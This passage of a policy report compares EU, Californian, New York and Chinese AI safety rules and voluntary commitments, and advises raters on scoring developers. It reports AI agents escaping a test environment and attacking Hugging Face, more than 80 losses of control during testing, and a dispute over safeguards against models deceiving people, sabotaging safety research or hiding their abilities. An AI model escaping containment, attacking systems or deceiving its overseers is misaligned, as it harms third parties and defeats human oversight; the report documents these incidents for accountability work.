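The duties in Articles 53 and 55 apply whether or not a company signs the code of practice. A company that doesn't sign must show the Commission "alternative adequate means of compliance". It might submit its own framework and evaluation records and explain how they satisfy each part of Article 55. Once the EU has harmonised technical standards for these duties, a company that follows them will be legally presumed to comply with the duties to the extent that the standards cover them.

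The Commission's list of signatories, as it stood on 9 September 2026, had 21 companies that signed the whole code:

| Position on the code | Companies |
|---|---|
| Signed all three chapters | OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, Amazon, Mistral AI, IBM and Cohere; also Aleph Alpha, Black Forest Labs, ServiceNow, WRITER, Pleias, LINAGORA, Bria AI, Domyn, Dweve, Fastweb, Almawave, Open Hippo and AI Studio Delta |
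| Signed only the safety and security chapter | xAI |
| Publicly declined | Meta |
| Not on the list | Alibaba, DeepSeek, Z.ai and every other major Chinese developer |

Meta called the code too restrictive, and xAI criticized the parts it didn't sign as "overreach", according to TechInformed. xAI must show by other means that it meets the transparency and copyright duties. The Chinese developers' absence from the list is weaker evidence than Meta's refusal, since a company may have not signed the code without publicly rejecting it.

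The list also changes. The European Commission's April 2026 copy had 28 full signatories. By September, eight of them, all small organisations, were no longer listed, and AI Studio Delta had joined. A rater who scores signatures should record the date of the copy used.

### Enforcement since August 2026

For the first year, the AI Office could talk to providers about their duties but couldn't penalise them. Its enforcement powers began on 2 August 2026. The European Commission says the office can now request information, demand access to a model for evaluation, require measures to reduce risk, issue fines, and make a provider restrict, withdraw or recall a model. The office still prefers to start with technical discussions and uses its formal powers when those discussions are insufficient.

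The maximum fine is 3% of worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher, according to ai-act-law.eu's *Art. 101 AI Act Fines for providers of general-purpose AI models*. The 3% limit applies above a turnover of €500 million, so a developer with a turnover of €10 billion could be fined up to €300 million. The Commission can fine a provider only if it finds that the provider acted intentionally or negligently. Besides breaches of the main duties, it can fine a provider for misleading answers or for refusing access to a model.

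The AI Office took its first formal step within weeks, when it sent requests for information. *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*, by Mätzler, whose firm represents model providers, dates the requests to 24 August. Mondaq's *The European Commission’s First Use Of EU AI Act Investigatory Powers* dates them to 29 August and describes two sets. One asked leading developers about security, independent evaluation and monitoring after launch. The other went to more than 30 companies that hadn't published a training summary and hadn't taken part in the AI Office's informal discussions.

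The two sets mean different things for a score. A missing training summary is already evidence of a possible breach, because Article 53 requires developers to publish one. The safety questions went to leading developers generally, so receiving one isn't evidence of wrongdoing. The Commission also hasn't published the list of recipients.

On 11 September, Commission spokesman Thomas Regnier said the Commission could restrict, withdraw or recall models in extreme cases. Cornelißen (2026) notes in *EU droht KI-Anbietern mit Modell-Rückruf* that the Commission had not previously raised a recall publicly over specific incidents. On 6 November, the Commission sent OpenAI and Anthropic more questions about the escaped agents. It asked how many incidents had occurred, which models were involved, which incidents took place in Europe and how the companies had changed their practices, according to Diário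 de Notícias' *Bruxelas quer mais explicações da OpenAI e da Anthropic*.

Virkkunen said that the companies had reported incidents, but the Commission lacked a full picture and had learned of some cases from the press. She added that companies sometimes don't know what their own agents are doing. Even a company that reports everything it notices may therefore miss some incidents, so a rater can't use the number of reported incidents to measure safety without knowing how well each company monitors its systems.

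As of early December 2026, the Commission appears not to have fined a model provider under the Act, ordered one to change a model, or opened formal proceedings against one. Such cases may take years. Rijo (2026), in *EU draft lets AI Office restart 5-year fining clock*, reports that a draft of the Commission's procedural rules would let six kinds of investigative step restart the five-year period for imposing a fine, up to a limit of ten years.

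The absence of a penalty is thus weak evidence of compliance. Lawfare's *How Much Power Does the EU AI Office Actually Have?* cites a finding by Pour Demain, a policy organisation, that the office's planned staff and budget look inadequate for its work. Uuk (2026) reports in *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115* that Pour Demain and others have since written to EU leaders that the most demanding duties depend on what providers declare about themselves. They want the EU to build the capacity to verify those claims, including evaluation results.

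### California's SB 53

Governor Gavin Newsom signed California's SB 53, the Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, on 29 September 2025, and it took effect on 1 January 2026. It covers "frontier developers", meaning those that have trained, or started to train, a foundation model with more than 10^26 operations, ten times the EU's threshold for systemic risk. By the rule of thumb above, a model trained on 15 trillion tokens would reach California's threshold if it used about 1.1 trillion parameters per token, although later fine-tuning also counts toward the total.

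The heaviest duties fall on large frontier developers, whose revenue, together with that of their affiliates, exceeded $500 million in the previous year. A small laboratory owned by a large group can therefore count as large. These companies must publish a safety framework and follow it. The framework has to explain, among other things:

- how the company decides whether a model could pose a catastrophic risk, and what safeguards it then applies
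- how it uses outside parties to assess risks and safeguards
- how it protects unreleased weights from theft
- how it manages risks from using its models internally

The law defines catastrophic risk as a foreseeable and material risk that a model will contribute to the death or serious injury of more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion in damage, in a single incident. The harm must come from a model helping with chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons, carrying out cyberattacks or serious crimes without meaningful human oversight, or evading the control of its developer or user. This list is close to the EU's but doesn't include manipulation as a separate category.

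When they launch a new frontier model, all frontier developers must publish a transparency report with basic facts such as the model's intended uses and restrictions. Large developers must also summarize their catastrophic risk assessments and say how far outside evaluators were involved. They can redact details to protect trade secrets or security, but must explain the redactions as far as they can. They also send the state's Office of Emergency Services regular summaries of the risks from internal use.

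Frontier developers must report a critical safety incident to the same office within 15 days of discovering it. If the incident poses an imminent risk of death or serious injury, they must tell an appropriate authority within 24 hours. Deception by a model to get around its developer's controls can count as an incident if it happens outside a test designed to provoke such behaviour and shows a materially higher catastrophic risk. The Chinese duty to report doesn't clearly cover such deception. But a loss of control counts under the Californian law only if it causes death or bodily injury, so an agent that damages another company's computers may fall outside that clause.

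Under SB 53, the state attorney general can seek penalties of up to $1 million per violation. That is small compared with the EU's maximum, but the law also protects employees who report serious dangers, which may help expose violations. It doesn't require an outside audit, so a company that made little use of outside evaluators can comply by truthfully saying so.

### New York's RAISE Act and Illinois's SB 315

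Governor Kathy Hochul signed New York's RAISE Act in December 2025 after agreeing with legislators to bring it closer to California's law. It takes effect on 1 January 2027. It also applies mainly to developers with more than $500 million in revenue that train models using more than 10^26 operations, and requires them to publish their safety frameworks.

New York's RAISE Act gives developers 72 hours to report an incident after determining that it has occurred, compared with 15 days in California. The law also creates an oversight office within the state's Department of Financial Services. The attorney general can seek up to $1 million for a first violation and up to $3 million for later ones. A rating that uses evidence from 2026 shouldn't count RAISE as a legal duty, although a company that already reports within 72 hours has adopted the stricter practice early.

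The coverage, audit terms, starting date and penalties of Illinois's SB 315 have not been confirmed for this report, so a rater should check the enacted text before giving or withholding credit for it. The audit terms matter most, because neither California nor New York requires developers to hire an outside auditor. The rater should check whether the law requires an audit, whether the auditor must be independent, and whether the audit examines the company's conduct or only its documents.

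### How publishing a safety framework became a legal duty

Anthropic published its Responsible Scaling Policy in September 2023, when no law required such a document. OpenAI followed with its Preparedness Framework in December 2023, and Google DeepMind with its Frontier Safety Framework in May 2024. Other companies promised in the Seoul commitments later that month to publish their own frameworks.

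From 2 August 2025, Article 55 of the EU AI Act required providers of systemic-risk models to assess and mitigate risks, and the code of practice made a written framework the standard way to show this. The AI Office receives the framework, but the public may see only a summary or nothing. California began requiring large frontier developers to publish their frameworks on 1 January 2026, and New York's publication requirement takes effect a year later.

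Publishing a framework was voluntary for Anthropic in 2024, but California's SB 53 requires it in 2026, so a rater who gives a point for publication is now rewarding legal compliance. The law still lets each company choose its own risk thresholds and safeguards, and a company that commits to stop deployment at a clearly defined result does more than one that promises to "consider" the risk.

Under SB 53, a large developer that ignores its own framework risks a penalty in California, whereas before 2026 it mainly risked criticism. The law also bars it from making false or misleading statements about its compliance with the framework. The developer can still weaken its framework, but must publish any material change and the reasons for it within 30 days. Companies therefore have some incentive to promise less, since the attorney general might enforce any precise commitment.

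### Whether federal law overrides the states

A federal statute could displace these state duties. In July 2025 the Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove a proposed moratorium on state AI laws from a budget bill. On 11 December 2025 President Donald Trump signed an executive order directing the Justice Department to set up a task force to challenge state AI laws in court. He also asked advisers to draft a federal law that would override many of those laws. An executive order can't repeal a state statute, so SB 53 took effect three weeks later as planned.

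Uuk summarises a Financial Times report that Democrats won both chambers of Congress in the November 2026 elections, partly because of voters' concerns about AI and data centres. This may make a broad federal override of state laws harder to pass, but Congress could still pass a law with its own duties. Under SB 53, California can let developers meet its incident-reporting duty by following an equivalent federal rule. Before scoring, a rater should check whether Congress has passed an override and whether a court has blocked the state law in question.

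### Four practices under the different laws

| Place | Safety framework | Dangerous-capability tests | Incident reports | Outside audit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU, models with systemic risk | Risk assessment and mitigation required; the code asks for a framework, which goes to the AI Office | Required | Required, to the AI Office; the code sets deadlines of 2 to 15 days | No audit; the code asks for outside evaluation, with exceptions |
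| California, SB 53 | Large developers must publish one and follow it | Large developers must publish their approach and summaries of their assessments; no set tests | Required within 15 days, or 24 hours if lives are at imminent risk | Not required; large developers must disclose the role of outside evaluators |
| New York, RAISE, from 1 January 2027 | Large developers must publish one | Large developers must describe their approach; no set tests | Required within 72 hours | Not required |
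| Illinois, SB 315 | Unconfirmed | Unconfirmed | Unconfirmed | Unconfirmed |
| China | Not required | Not required for severe risks; content tests only | Required for illegal content and illegal use | Not required |

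## Comparing the Seoul and the Chinese commitments clause by clause

Raters often check whether a developer signed the Seoul commitments, but most large Chinese developers signed a different text seven months later. Signatories of either text promise to test their models, put someone in charge of safety and tell the public about risks. Only the Seoul signatories promise to say at what level risks would be intolerable, and to hold back a model if they can't bring its risks below that level.

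### How the two texts arose

The British and South Korean governments announced the Seoul commitments on 21 May 2024, the opening day of the AI Seoul Summit. The UK government's *Historic first as companies spanning North America, Asia, Europe and Middle East* (2024) lists 16 signatories. Only one of them, Zhipu AI (now also known as Z.ai), was Chinese. Four more companies joined on or shortly before 7 February 2025, when the British government updated its list. MLex (2025) identifies them as the chipmaker Nvidia, the American start-up Magic, and the Chinese developers MiniMax and 01.AI. All signatories were supposed to publish a safety framework by the next summit, which began in Paris on 10 February 2025.

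Seventeen Chinese companies endorsed the Chinese commitments on 24 December 2024. According to Concordia AI's *AI Safety in China #19* (2025), the text came from China's AI Industry Alliance. The alliance is a close partner of the China Academy of Information and Communications Technology (CAICT), the industry ministry's think tank.

The alliance had already released a draft "joint pledge" on self-discipline in May 2019 (New America, *Translation*, 2019). Singer (2025), in *DeepSeek and Other Chinese Firms Converge with Western Companies on AI Promises*, says that the alliance's work in 2019 and 2020 laid the foundation for China's binding rules on recommendation algorithms and deepfakes. A Chinese company might therefore treat the 2024 commitments as a preview of regulation, even though they are still voluntary.

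### Why few Chinese companies joined at Seoul

Singer reports that the organisers approached Chinese companies before the summit, and he doesn't think the low turnout necessarily reflected a lack of interest. He gives no direct account of the companies' reasons, so what follows is partly inference.

The Chinese government did not join the summit's main agreements. The Australian government's *The Seoul Declaration by countries attending the AI Seoul Summit* (2024) lists ten countries and the European Union, but not China. Freshfields' *Seoul Summit sees further developments in international governance of frontier AI* (2024) notes that China was also not among the 27 nations that agreed to work on shared risk thresholds. A Chinese company that signed the Seoul commitments would have made a promise to two foreign governments in a process its own government hadn't endorsed. The Seoul text also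 expects companies to set their thresholds with input from their home governments "as appropriate", which is awkward if the home government hasn't taken a position.

Singer adds that red lines could look too restrictive when Beijing wanted to show support for AI after its crackdown on technology companies. He also thinks policy ideas last longer in China if they have visibly Chinese roots. For example, China launched its own Global AI Governance Initiative two weeks before it signed the British-led Bletchley Declaration in November 2023. On this view, the December text is a domestic version of the Seoul one.

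Chinese companies could still sign, as Zhipu, MiniMax and 01.AI did. But a missing signature is weaker evidence about a Chinese company's attitude to severe risks than about an American company's.

### Who signed what

| Text signed | Companies |
|---|---|
| Seoul only (17) | Amazon, Anthropic, Cohere, G42, Google, IBM, Inflection AI, Magic, Meta, Microsoft, Mistral AI, Naver, Nvidia, OpenAI, Samsung Electronics, Technology Innovation Institute, xAI |
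| Both (3) | Zhipu AI (Z.ai), MiniMax, 01.AI |
| Chinese only, December 2024 (14) | 360, Alibaba, Ant Group, Baidu, ByteDance (through its subsidiary Volcano Engine), China Mobile, China Telecom's AI company, DeepSeek, Fourth Paradigm, Huawei, iFlytek, Megvii, SenseTime, Tencent |

Moonshot AI, which makes the Kimi models, is on neither list.

A rater who searches for a company by its usual English name may miss that it signed. *Artificial Intelligence Safety Commitments (China AI Industry Alliance)* (2024), an entry in the AGORA database of AI policy documents, translates some company names literally, so DeepSeek appears as "DeepQuest", 01.AI as "Zero One Everything" and MiniMax as "Shanghai Xiyu".

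### The two texts side by side

The Seoul commitments have eight numbered paragraphs and a list of best practices, all of which AGORA's *Frontier AI Safety Commitments, AI Seoul Summit 2024* (2024) reproduces. The Chinese commitments have six numbered paragraphs. The last column of the table shows how they compare with the Seoul text.

| Practice | Seoul signatories promise to | Chinese signatories promise to | Chinese text is |
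|---|---|---|---|
| Risk identification | Assess risks across the life cycle, including before deployment | Manage risks throughout development and deployment, with clear processes for identifying and handling them | Equivalent |
| Red-teaming | Use internal and external testers to look for severe and novel threats | Have a specialist team test models before each release or update | Weaker |
| Thresholds | Define when a severe risk becomes intolerable, and check how close a model is | Set "safety risk baselines" | Weaker |
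| Holding a model back | Not develop or deploy a model if they can't keep its risks below the thresholds | (nothing) | Silent |
| Published framework | Publish one by the Paris summit in February 2025 | (nothing) | Silent |
| Security of model weights | Protect unreleased weights, including against insiders | Protect and test the infrastructure that runs AI systems | Weaker |
| Transparency | Report on how they keep the commitments, and on models' capabilities and limitations | Disclose safety practices, and models' functions, limitations and risks | Equivalent |
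| Outside scrutiny | Explain what part outsiders play, if any, in assessing risks and checking compliance | Accept oversight from society in general | Weaker |
| Governance | Assign roles, responsibilities and enough resources | Set up a safety team or structure and name the person responsible | Equivalent |
| Open release of models | (nothing specific) | Take suitable safety measures when open-sourcing | Stronger |
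| Data security | (nothing specific) | Guard against poisoned training data, and encrypt and restrict access to users' data | Stronger |

Some of these judgements depend on the Chinese wording, because the official English version differs from it in several places. Secrss' *China Artificial Intelligence Security and Safety Commitments Framework* (2025) reprints a revised version of the commitments in both languages, and Concordia AI's *Special Edition* (2025) confirms that the first five did not change.

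**Red-teaming** is adversarial testing. The Chinese commitment is more precise about timing than its Seoul counterpart, since it applies to every release and every update. But for large models it calls for tests of general understanding, reasoning and decision-making, and of performance in industry, education, healthcare, finance and law. A company could keep this promise by checking whether its model gives reliable medical advice, without testing whether it helps someone make a pathogen. The commitment also doesn't call for outside testers. The English version says experts will test "rigorously", but the Chinese version has no equivalent word.

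**Thresholds.** The nearest Chinese term to a threshold is 安全风险基线, "safety risk baseline". In computer security, a baseline is usually the minimum protection a system must have, whereas a threshold in the Seoul sense is the point at which the danger becomes too great. A company might set a baseline of refusing 95% of harmful requests without deciding what test result would stop a launch. The Chinese text calls for baselines that "fit actual needs", translated as "realistic" in the English version. Neither version specifies whose needs count or what a company must do when a model falls short. Seoul signatories have to explain how they chose their thresholds, give specific examples of intolerable situations, and define the thresholds so that someone can assess whether a model has crossed them.

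**Holding a model back.** In the extreme, Seoul signatories promise "not to develop or deploy a model or system at all". Each company still sets its own threshold and judges its own safeguards. It may also change its approach if it tells the public why. Several American signatories have since weakened their pledges to pause, and a rater can hold them to account for that. A company that signed only the Chinese text has made no such promise. Its processes for handling risks could include cancelling a launch, but this isn't in the text.

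**A published framework.** The fifth Chinese commitment covers disclosure of safety practices in general, which a company could satisfy with a few paragraphs on its website. The Chinese pledges also have undefined timelines, which AI Safety in China contrasted with the Paris deadline. Neither DeepSeek nor Alibaba promised to publish a safety framework by February 2025, so it would be wrong to mark either company as having broken such a promise.

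**Weights.** The Chinese text never mentions model weights or theft by employees, but its fourth commitment requires regular penetration tests, in which specialists try to break into the company's systems, and an emergency plan that assigns responsibilities. These measures would make it harder to steal the weights of a deployed model, though not necessarily those of a model still in training, so it is fairer to call the text "weaker" on this point than "silent". For a developer that publishes its weights, the Chinese promise on open-sourcing may matter more, although the text doesn't specify any measures.

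In the Chinese text of the third commitment, companies undertake to keep their models from unlawfully revealing trade secrets, personal information and documents that users upload. The English version renders this as "prevent unauthorized outputs by AI models", which looks like a promise to censor.

**Transparency.** The Chinese text is firmer than its English translation. It says that companies will publicly disclose (公开披露) a model's functions, uses and limitations, while the translation only says they will "provide clear information". But 功能 means functions or features, so a company could comply without discussing a dangerous capability. Seoul signatories may withhold information that would increase risk, or commercial secrets whose disclosure would do more harm than good. They should then share the details with trusted bodies such as their home governments. The Chinese text has no such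 exception and no provision for sharing details privately.

**Outside scrutiny.** The Chinese preamble says companies accept supervision from all parts of society, but gives no way to carry it out. The Seoul version isn't very demanding either, because a company can meet it by truthfully saying that no outsider is involved, but that at least gives raters an answer they can use. Seoul signatories also promise to reward outsiders who find and report vulnerabilities.

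The texts also differ in scope. The Seoul commitments apply only to models that match or exceed the most advanced ones, so a signatory whose best model lags behind could argue that they don't yet apply to it. The Chinese commitments cover AI models generally.

Finally, a promise missing from the Chinese text may already be law in China. Seoul signatories promise to help users recognise AI-generated audio and images. The Chinese commitments don't mention this, but China's labelling rules already require it. A rater should record the omission when comparing promises but ignore it when comparing practices.

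### The July 2025 revision and what companies have disclosed

CAICT and several partners released a revised text on 26 July 2025 at the World AI Conference in Shanghai, under the name of the China AI Safety and Development Association. The association is a coalition of universities, state-backed laboratories and think tanks that presents itself as China's counterpart to other countries' AI safety institutes.

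The sixth commitment changed most. In December 2024, companies promised to research risks in new applications, including "uncontrollable elements" in AI agents and in embodied AI, such as robots. The revised version drops those examples and commits companies to assessing how people might misuse AI in frontier fields and to preventing misuse in high-risk situations. The change brings the text closer to Seoul on misuse but removes the only explicit reference to AI that people can't control. Concordia AI notes that the new version doesn't define the frontier risks it refers to. A new seventh commitment covers international dialogue, sharing methods for managing risk, and public education.

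The revision didn't add thresholds, a promise to hold back a dangerous model, or a deadline. None of the table's nine comparisons with Seoul would change.

It is less clear who has endorsed the new version. Concordia AI found five additional signatories on the commitments' website (Honor, Sangfor, Vivo, Qi An-Xin and ZTE), which would bring the total to 22. *Is China Serious About AI Safety?* (Elmgren, Singer and Guest, 2025) describes DeepSeek as conspicuously absent from the second round. A reader commented under the article that this is misleading because the second round was only a plan for future work that companies hadn't yet been asked to sign. The dispute affects only the last two commitments, so a rater can still score DeepSeek on the first five, which it signed in December 2024.

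CAICT set signatories a deadline of 15 March 2025 to send details of what they were doing, including the structure of their safety teams and the datasets they use for safety evaluations. It also encouraged them to share their methods for evaluating risk, and cited OpenAI's Preparedness Framework and Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy as references. The public result in July was short summaries of 43 common practices. Concordia AI calls them relatively generic and says they give little detail about individual companies, so they can't support a score for any one company.

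CAICT said at the time that further disclosure and testing would follow. In February 2026, China Daily reported that an international review of AI safety had highlighted the commitments. The newspaper still described them as the work of 17 companies. Before scoring a Chinese developer, a rater should check the commitments' website for newer disclosures and ask the company what it sent to CAICT.

### Do the texts converge?

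Singer, a fellow at the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace, makes the fullest case that the Seoul and Chinese commitments are similar. Companies in both groups promise red-teaming, transparency, organisational changes and research, and some of the language is identical. He concludes that the Seoul text probably inspired the Chinese one, and he and his co-authors later wrote that the two closely mirror each other. CAICT's interest in OpenAI's and Anthropic's frameworks supports this account. So does a July 2025 speech by CAICT's head, Yu Xiaohui, who warned that people could misuse advanced AI for chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons.

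Singer acknowledges that the Seoul commitments centre on red lines, and that the Chinese ones contain more on data, infrastructure and open-source models. Concordia AI draws much the same comparison. However, Singer overstates one similarity. He writes that both sets of signatories promise red-teaming to identify severe threats, but the Chinese clause on red-teaming doesn't mention them.

Alex Colville argues in the China Media Project's *How China Sees AI Safety* (2025) that the convergence is imagined. He says Chinese companies understand "safety" through the national standard on generative AI, which puts political content first among its 31 risks. Ten of the 17 signatories contributed to that standard, which was in development when they made their promises. He reads a Chinese promise to red-team a model as largely a promise to run the question bank that regulators already expect.

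Colville also put politically sensitive questions to Chinese chatbots. When he asked about Uyghur cultural exchange programmes, DeepSeek's and Zhipu's models praised government policy and didn't recommend any programmes. This is good evidence of political control over answers, but it can't show whether the companies also test if their models will help with weapons. The wording of the commitments only partly supports his reading, because the clause on testing mentions neither socialist values nor political content. The AI Industry Alliance has also tested for more than political content. AI Safety in China describes an April 2024 benchmark that included questions on hazardous chemicals and on whether models show hostility to humanity.

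Singer and Colville mostly answer different questions. Singer asks whether companies in the two countries are moving in the same direction, and there is reasonable evidence that they are. Colville asks whether the same words commit them to the same conduct, and on severe risks they don't. Colville's question matters more for a score. Raters can also infer from his argument that if the only red-teaming a Chinese developer can show is the content test for its filing, its promise has added nothing to what the law already requires.

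### Three ways to score DeepSeek's signature

The simplest method is a yes-or-no indicator for signing the Seoul commitments. DeepSeek gets no credit under this method, and the Future of Life Institute's *Frontier AI Safety Commitments AI Seoul Summit 2024* (2025) correctly marks it as "Not Signed". But the indicator can't distinguish DeepSeek, which signed the Chinese commitments, from Moonshot AI, which signed neither text. It would therefore mislead a rater who wants to know whether DeepSeek has made any public safety commitments.

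A rater could instead treat the two texts as identical and give DeepSeek the same full credit as Anthropic. DeepSeek would then get points for thresholds and for a promise to hold back dangerous models, neither of which is in the text it signed. The mistake can also hurt DeepSeek if the rater later penalises it for missing the Paris deadline.

Scoring clause by clause avoids both errors. Suppose an equivalent clause earns one point, a weaker clause earns half a point and a missing clause earns nothing. For the nine practices in the Seoul text, DeepSeek has three equivalent clauses (3 points), four weaker ones (2 points) and none for the other two, so it scores 5 out of 9. The rater can then add the two practices that appear only in the Chinese text.

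| Method | DeepSeek (Chinese text) | Anthropic (Seoul text) | MiniMax (both) | Moonshot AI (neither) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Yes or no for Seoul | No | Yes | Yes | No |
| Texts treated as identical | 9 of 9 | 9 of 9 | 9 of 9 | 0 of 9 |
| Clause by clause, Seoul practices only | 5 of 9 | 9 of 9 | 9 of 9 | 0 of 9 |
| Clause by clause, all practices | 7 of 11 | 9 of 11 | 11 of 11 | 0 of 11 |

The last row is fairer than the one above it, because if the rater uses the Seoul text as the template, a Chinese signatory can only lose points, even where its promises go further than Seoul's.

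The half point for a weaker clause is arbitrary. If weaker clauses earned nothing, DeepSeek would score 3 out of 9, and if they earned three quarters of a point, it would score 6. A rater should publish the judgement on each clause along with the total, so that readers can apply their own weights.

The choice of clauses matters even more. An indicator on severe risks might count only the three clauses on setting thresholds, holding a model back and publishing a framework. DeepSeek would then get half a point out of 3, or 17%, compared with 56% on all nine Seoul practices. The lower figure is the better guide to what DeepSeek has promised about severe risks, because the company's points on the other clauses are largely for general good management.

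MiniMax earned a perfect score by signing every commitment. However, METR's *Frontier AI Safety Policies*, a list by a non-profit that evaluates AI models, listed MiniMax among the Seoul signatories that had not published a framework. Because these points measure promises, they should carry little weight compared with indicators of what companies do.

A company can also promise more than the text it signed. If DeepSeek published a baseline that identified a severe risk, such as help with biological weapons, and the test result that would stop a release, it would deserve full credit for thresholds and for holding a model back, whether or not it had signed the Seoul commitments.

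## Checking that a duty or a promise was carried out

A company may sign every voluntary commitment and still do very little, or it may ignore a legal duty, so a rater needs separate evidence of what the company did. How much of that evidence is public depends on the kind of obligation.

| Obligation | What outsiders can see | What they can't see | Evidence on severe risks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chinese filing | The service, its provider and its filing number | The security assessment and test results | None, since the required test covers content |
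| EU code of practice | The list of signatories, and summaries in some cases | The full framework, model reports and incident reports | Probably detailed, but the AI Office holds it |
| California's SB 53 | The framework, transparency reports and summaries of risk assessments | Redacted details, and summaries of risks from internal use | Direct, but written by the company |
| Voluntary commitment | Whatever the company publishes | Everything else | Varies by company |

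The lack of a public document is stronger evidence of a breach in some places than in others. A large developer with no public framework is probably breaking the law in California, but in the EU only the AI Office normally sees a company's model report, so the lack of a public copy doesn't suggest a breach.

### Chinese filing lists and enforcement

China's internet regulator, 国家网信办, reported on 20 November 2026 that 1,245 generative AI services had completed filing by 31 October (*关于发布生成式人工智能服务已备案信息的公告（2026年9月至10月）*). Another 955 apps and features had completed registration with local offices, a separate procedure for products that call a model someone else has already filed. Providers must display the model's name and its filing or registration number prominently in the product or on its details page.

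A rater can therefore open a Chinese chatbot, find the number and look it up in the published lists. A match proves that the provider completed the procedure for that service. It doesn't show how well the model did, how hard the questions were, or whether the provider has since replaced the model. If the number belongs to a registered app, the underlying assessment was for another company's model, so the app's maker shouldn't get credit for it.

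Filing also does little to separate good developers from bad ones. The regulator added 133 services in September and October, about two a day, and all 1,245 services on file have the same credential. The total was 1,112 at the end of August, according to 第一财经's *国家网信办：7月至8月新增124款生成式人工智能服务完成备案* (2026), so it rose by exactly the number added. Either no service lost its filing in those two months, or the regulator doesn't subtract the ones that do, so the total can't be relied on as a count of services in good standing.

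Penalties would be better evidence of how companies behave. Without penalty figures from China's enforcement campaigns, or tests of how much AI content the services label, a rater can't estimate how common violations are or tell which developers committed them. Compliance with the labelling rules should stay "unconfirmed" until someone checks it.

When a regulator announces how many apps it removed in a campaign, a rater should ask how many it inspected, which rule the removed apps broke, and whether the model's developer or a small app maker was at fault. Whatever the answers, a campaign against unlabelled videos or pornographic content would show nothing about how developers handle severe risks.

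Testing labels is more practical than waiting for penalty records. If a rater downloads 100 generated images from one service and finds the required metadata in all of them, the rule of three (three divided by the sample size) puts the true failure rate below about 3% with 95% confidence. That result applies only to the product and type of file tested. The same test works in the EU, but an unmarked image that an older system generated in November is not evidence of a breach, because the transition period described in Legal 500's *The EU AI Act After The Digital Omnibus* (2026) was still running.

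### Downloaded weights and foreign interfaces

A filing is even weaker evidence for people who use a Chinese model outside the filed service. Someone in Berlin who runs an open model on a rented server, for example, is not using the filed chatbot or its filters. Many people probably use Chinese models outside the filed services. 聯合新聞網's *大陸生成式AI用戶破7億 普及率逾5成 從「嘗鮮」走入日常* (2026), from a Taiwanese news site, relays a claim by the state-run China Internet Network Information Center that Chinese teams made all top six models in a global ranking by number of calls. It also notes that DeepSeek and Moonshot AI have released very large open models.

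The filing may still help in rating a downloadable model. The Chinese test covers a model's unfiltered output, so the results would apply to the released weights if they are exactly the ones the developer tested. But an outsider usually can't confirm that, and anyone who downloads the weights can train the model to stop refusing requests. A rater who wants to score the downloadable model should record its exact version, test that copy, and test it again after a small amount of further training.

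A Chinese developer can offer overseas customers a version with different filters or a newer model, and the Interim Measures don't apply to a service that isn't offered on the mainland. The rater should therefore test the interface that customers in the relevant market use. European regulators may also hold evidence that Chinese regulators don't, because the European Commission's August requests for information went to Chinese companies as well, according to Arab48 (2026).

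The reverse also holds. Anthropic's absence from the Chinese lists is no mark against it if it doesn't serve the mainland public.

### Alleged breaches in California

The first public dispute over SB 53 came about six weeks after the law took effect. *OpenAI disputes watchdog’s claim it violated California’s new AI safety law* (Nolan, 2026) describes a complaint by the Midas Project, an AI watchdog group, about the coding model GPT-5.3-Codex. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, had said it was the first model to reach "high" cybersecurity risk under the company's own Preparedness Framework. The Midas Project said that the framework required safeguards at that level against the model deceiving people, sabotaging safety research or hiding its abilities, and that OpenAI launched the model without them.

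OpenAI replied that the extra safeguards apply only when high cyber risk is combined with long-range autonomy, the ability to work independently for long periods. It called its wording "ambiguous" and said it had clarified this in the model's safety report. It also said that GPT-5.3-Codex hadn't shown such autonomy in proxy tests, and that its internal Safety Advisory Group agreed, but it acknowledged having no definitive way to measure it. The Midas Project pointed out that an earlier, less advanced OpenAI model had already topped benchmarks for completing tasks autonomously. Nathan Calvin of Encode, a group that campaigns for AI regulation, read the relevant documents and didn't find them ambiguous.

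The attorney general's office wouldn't confirm or deny an investigation, and no public finding on the complaint appears to have followed by early December 2026. A rater should therefore record the complaint as disputed. Outsiders can judge the argument about the framework's wording, because the law made the framework public and binding, but they can't settle whether the model had enough autonomy to trigger the safeguards, which depends on OpenAI's tests and internal judgement.

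This dispute directly concerns severe risk, which no Chinese filing does. The Midas Project could identify a possible breach only because OpenAI had written down a fairly specific rule. A breach of a vaguer framework would have been harder to identify, so raters who counted complaints would penalise companies for making precise commitments.

On 16 November 2026, California sued OpenAI over a different matter. In July, OpenAI's agents had escaped from a test environment and attacked Hugging Face, a site where developers share AI models. Attorney General Rob Bonta opened an investigation and served a subpoena on OpenAI in late September. At the time, his office was also monitoring the wider industry's compliance with state law, according to the California Attorney General's *As Part of Ongoing Investigation, Attorney General Bonta Serves Investigative Subpoena* (2026).

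The first page of the California Attorney General's *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* cites the state's laws on unfair competition and public nuisance, not SB 53. A rater therefore shouldn't describe the case as an SB 53 prosecution. The case may still involve SB 53, because an unfair-competition claim can be based on a breach of another law.

The complaint contains claims of different strength:

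- **Acknowledged.** OpenAI accepts that the Hugging Face attack happened. Bonta also writes that the company admitted to his office that it had lost control of its agents more than 80 times during testing.
- **Alleged.** Bonta accuses OpenAI of ignoring or missing earlier signs of escape, breaking its own internal policies and misleading the public about its safeguards. He also says it answered his subpoenas with little beyond public information, blog posts and a few dozen redacted messages.
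- **Undecided.** No court has ruled on whether any of this broke the law.

OpenAI spokesman Drew Pusateri told the Associated Press that California's lawsuit singles out one company for a problem every major lab has identified (*California Sues OpenAI, Seeking Court-Ordered Changes After the Hugging Face Hack*, 2026). He said OpenAI had published technical and independent reports, strengthened its safeguards, and created a framework for identifying agents that act against its instructions.

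The figure of 80 is the most useful fact here for a rater, although it depends on what OpenAI counts as a loss of control. It became public because a state official could issue subpoenas, so a company may know of far more incidents than it has published. *California takes OpenAI to court over rogue AI behaviour* (Reuters, 2026) also reports that OpenAI and other developers often disclosed breakouts weeks or months late, and sometimes only after independent researchers had found them. On 16 September OpenAI promised to err on the side of transparency about such incidents. A rater can test that promise by comparing the date of each later incident with the date of its disclosure.

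Late disclosure to the public doesn't by itself prove a breach of SB 53, whose reporting duty is to a state office.

### What the Commission's requests have established

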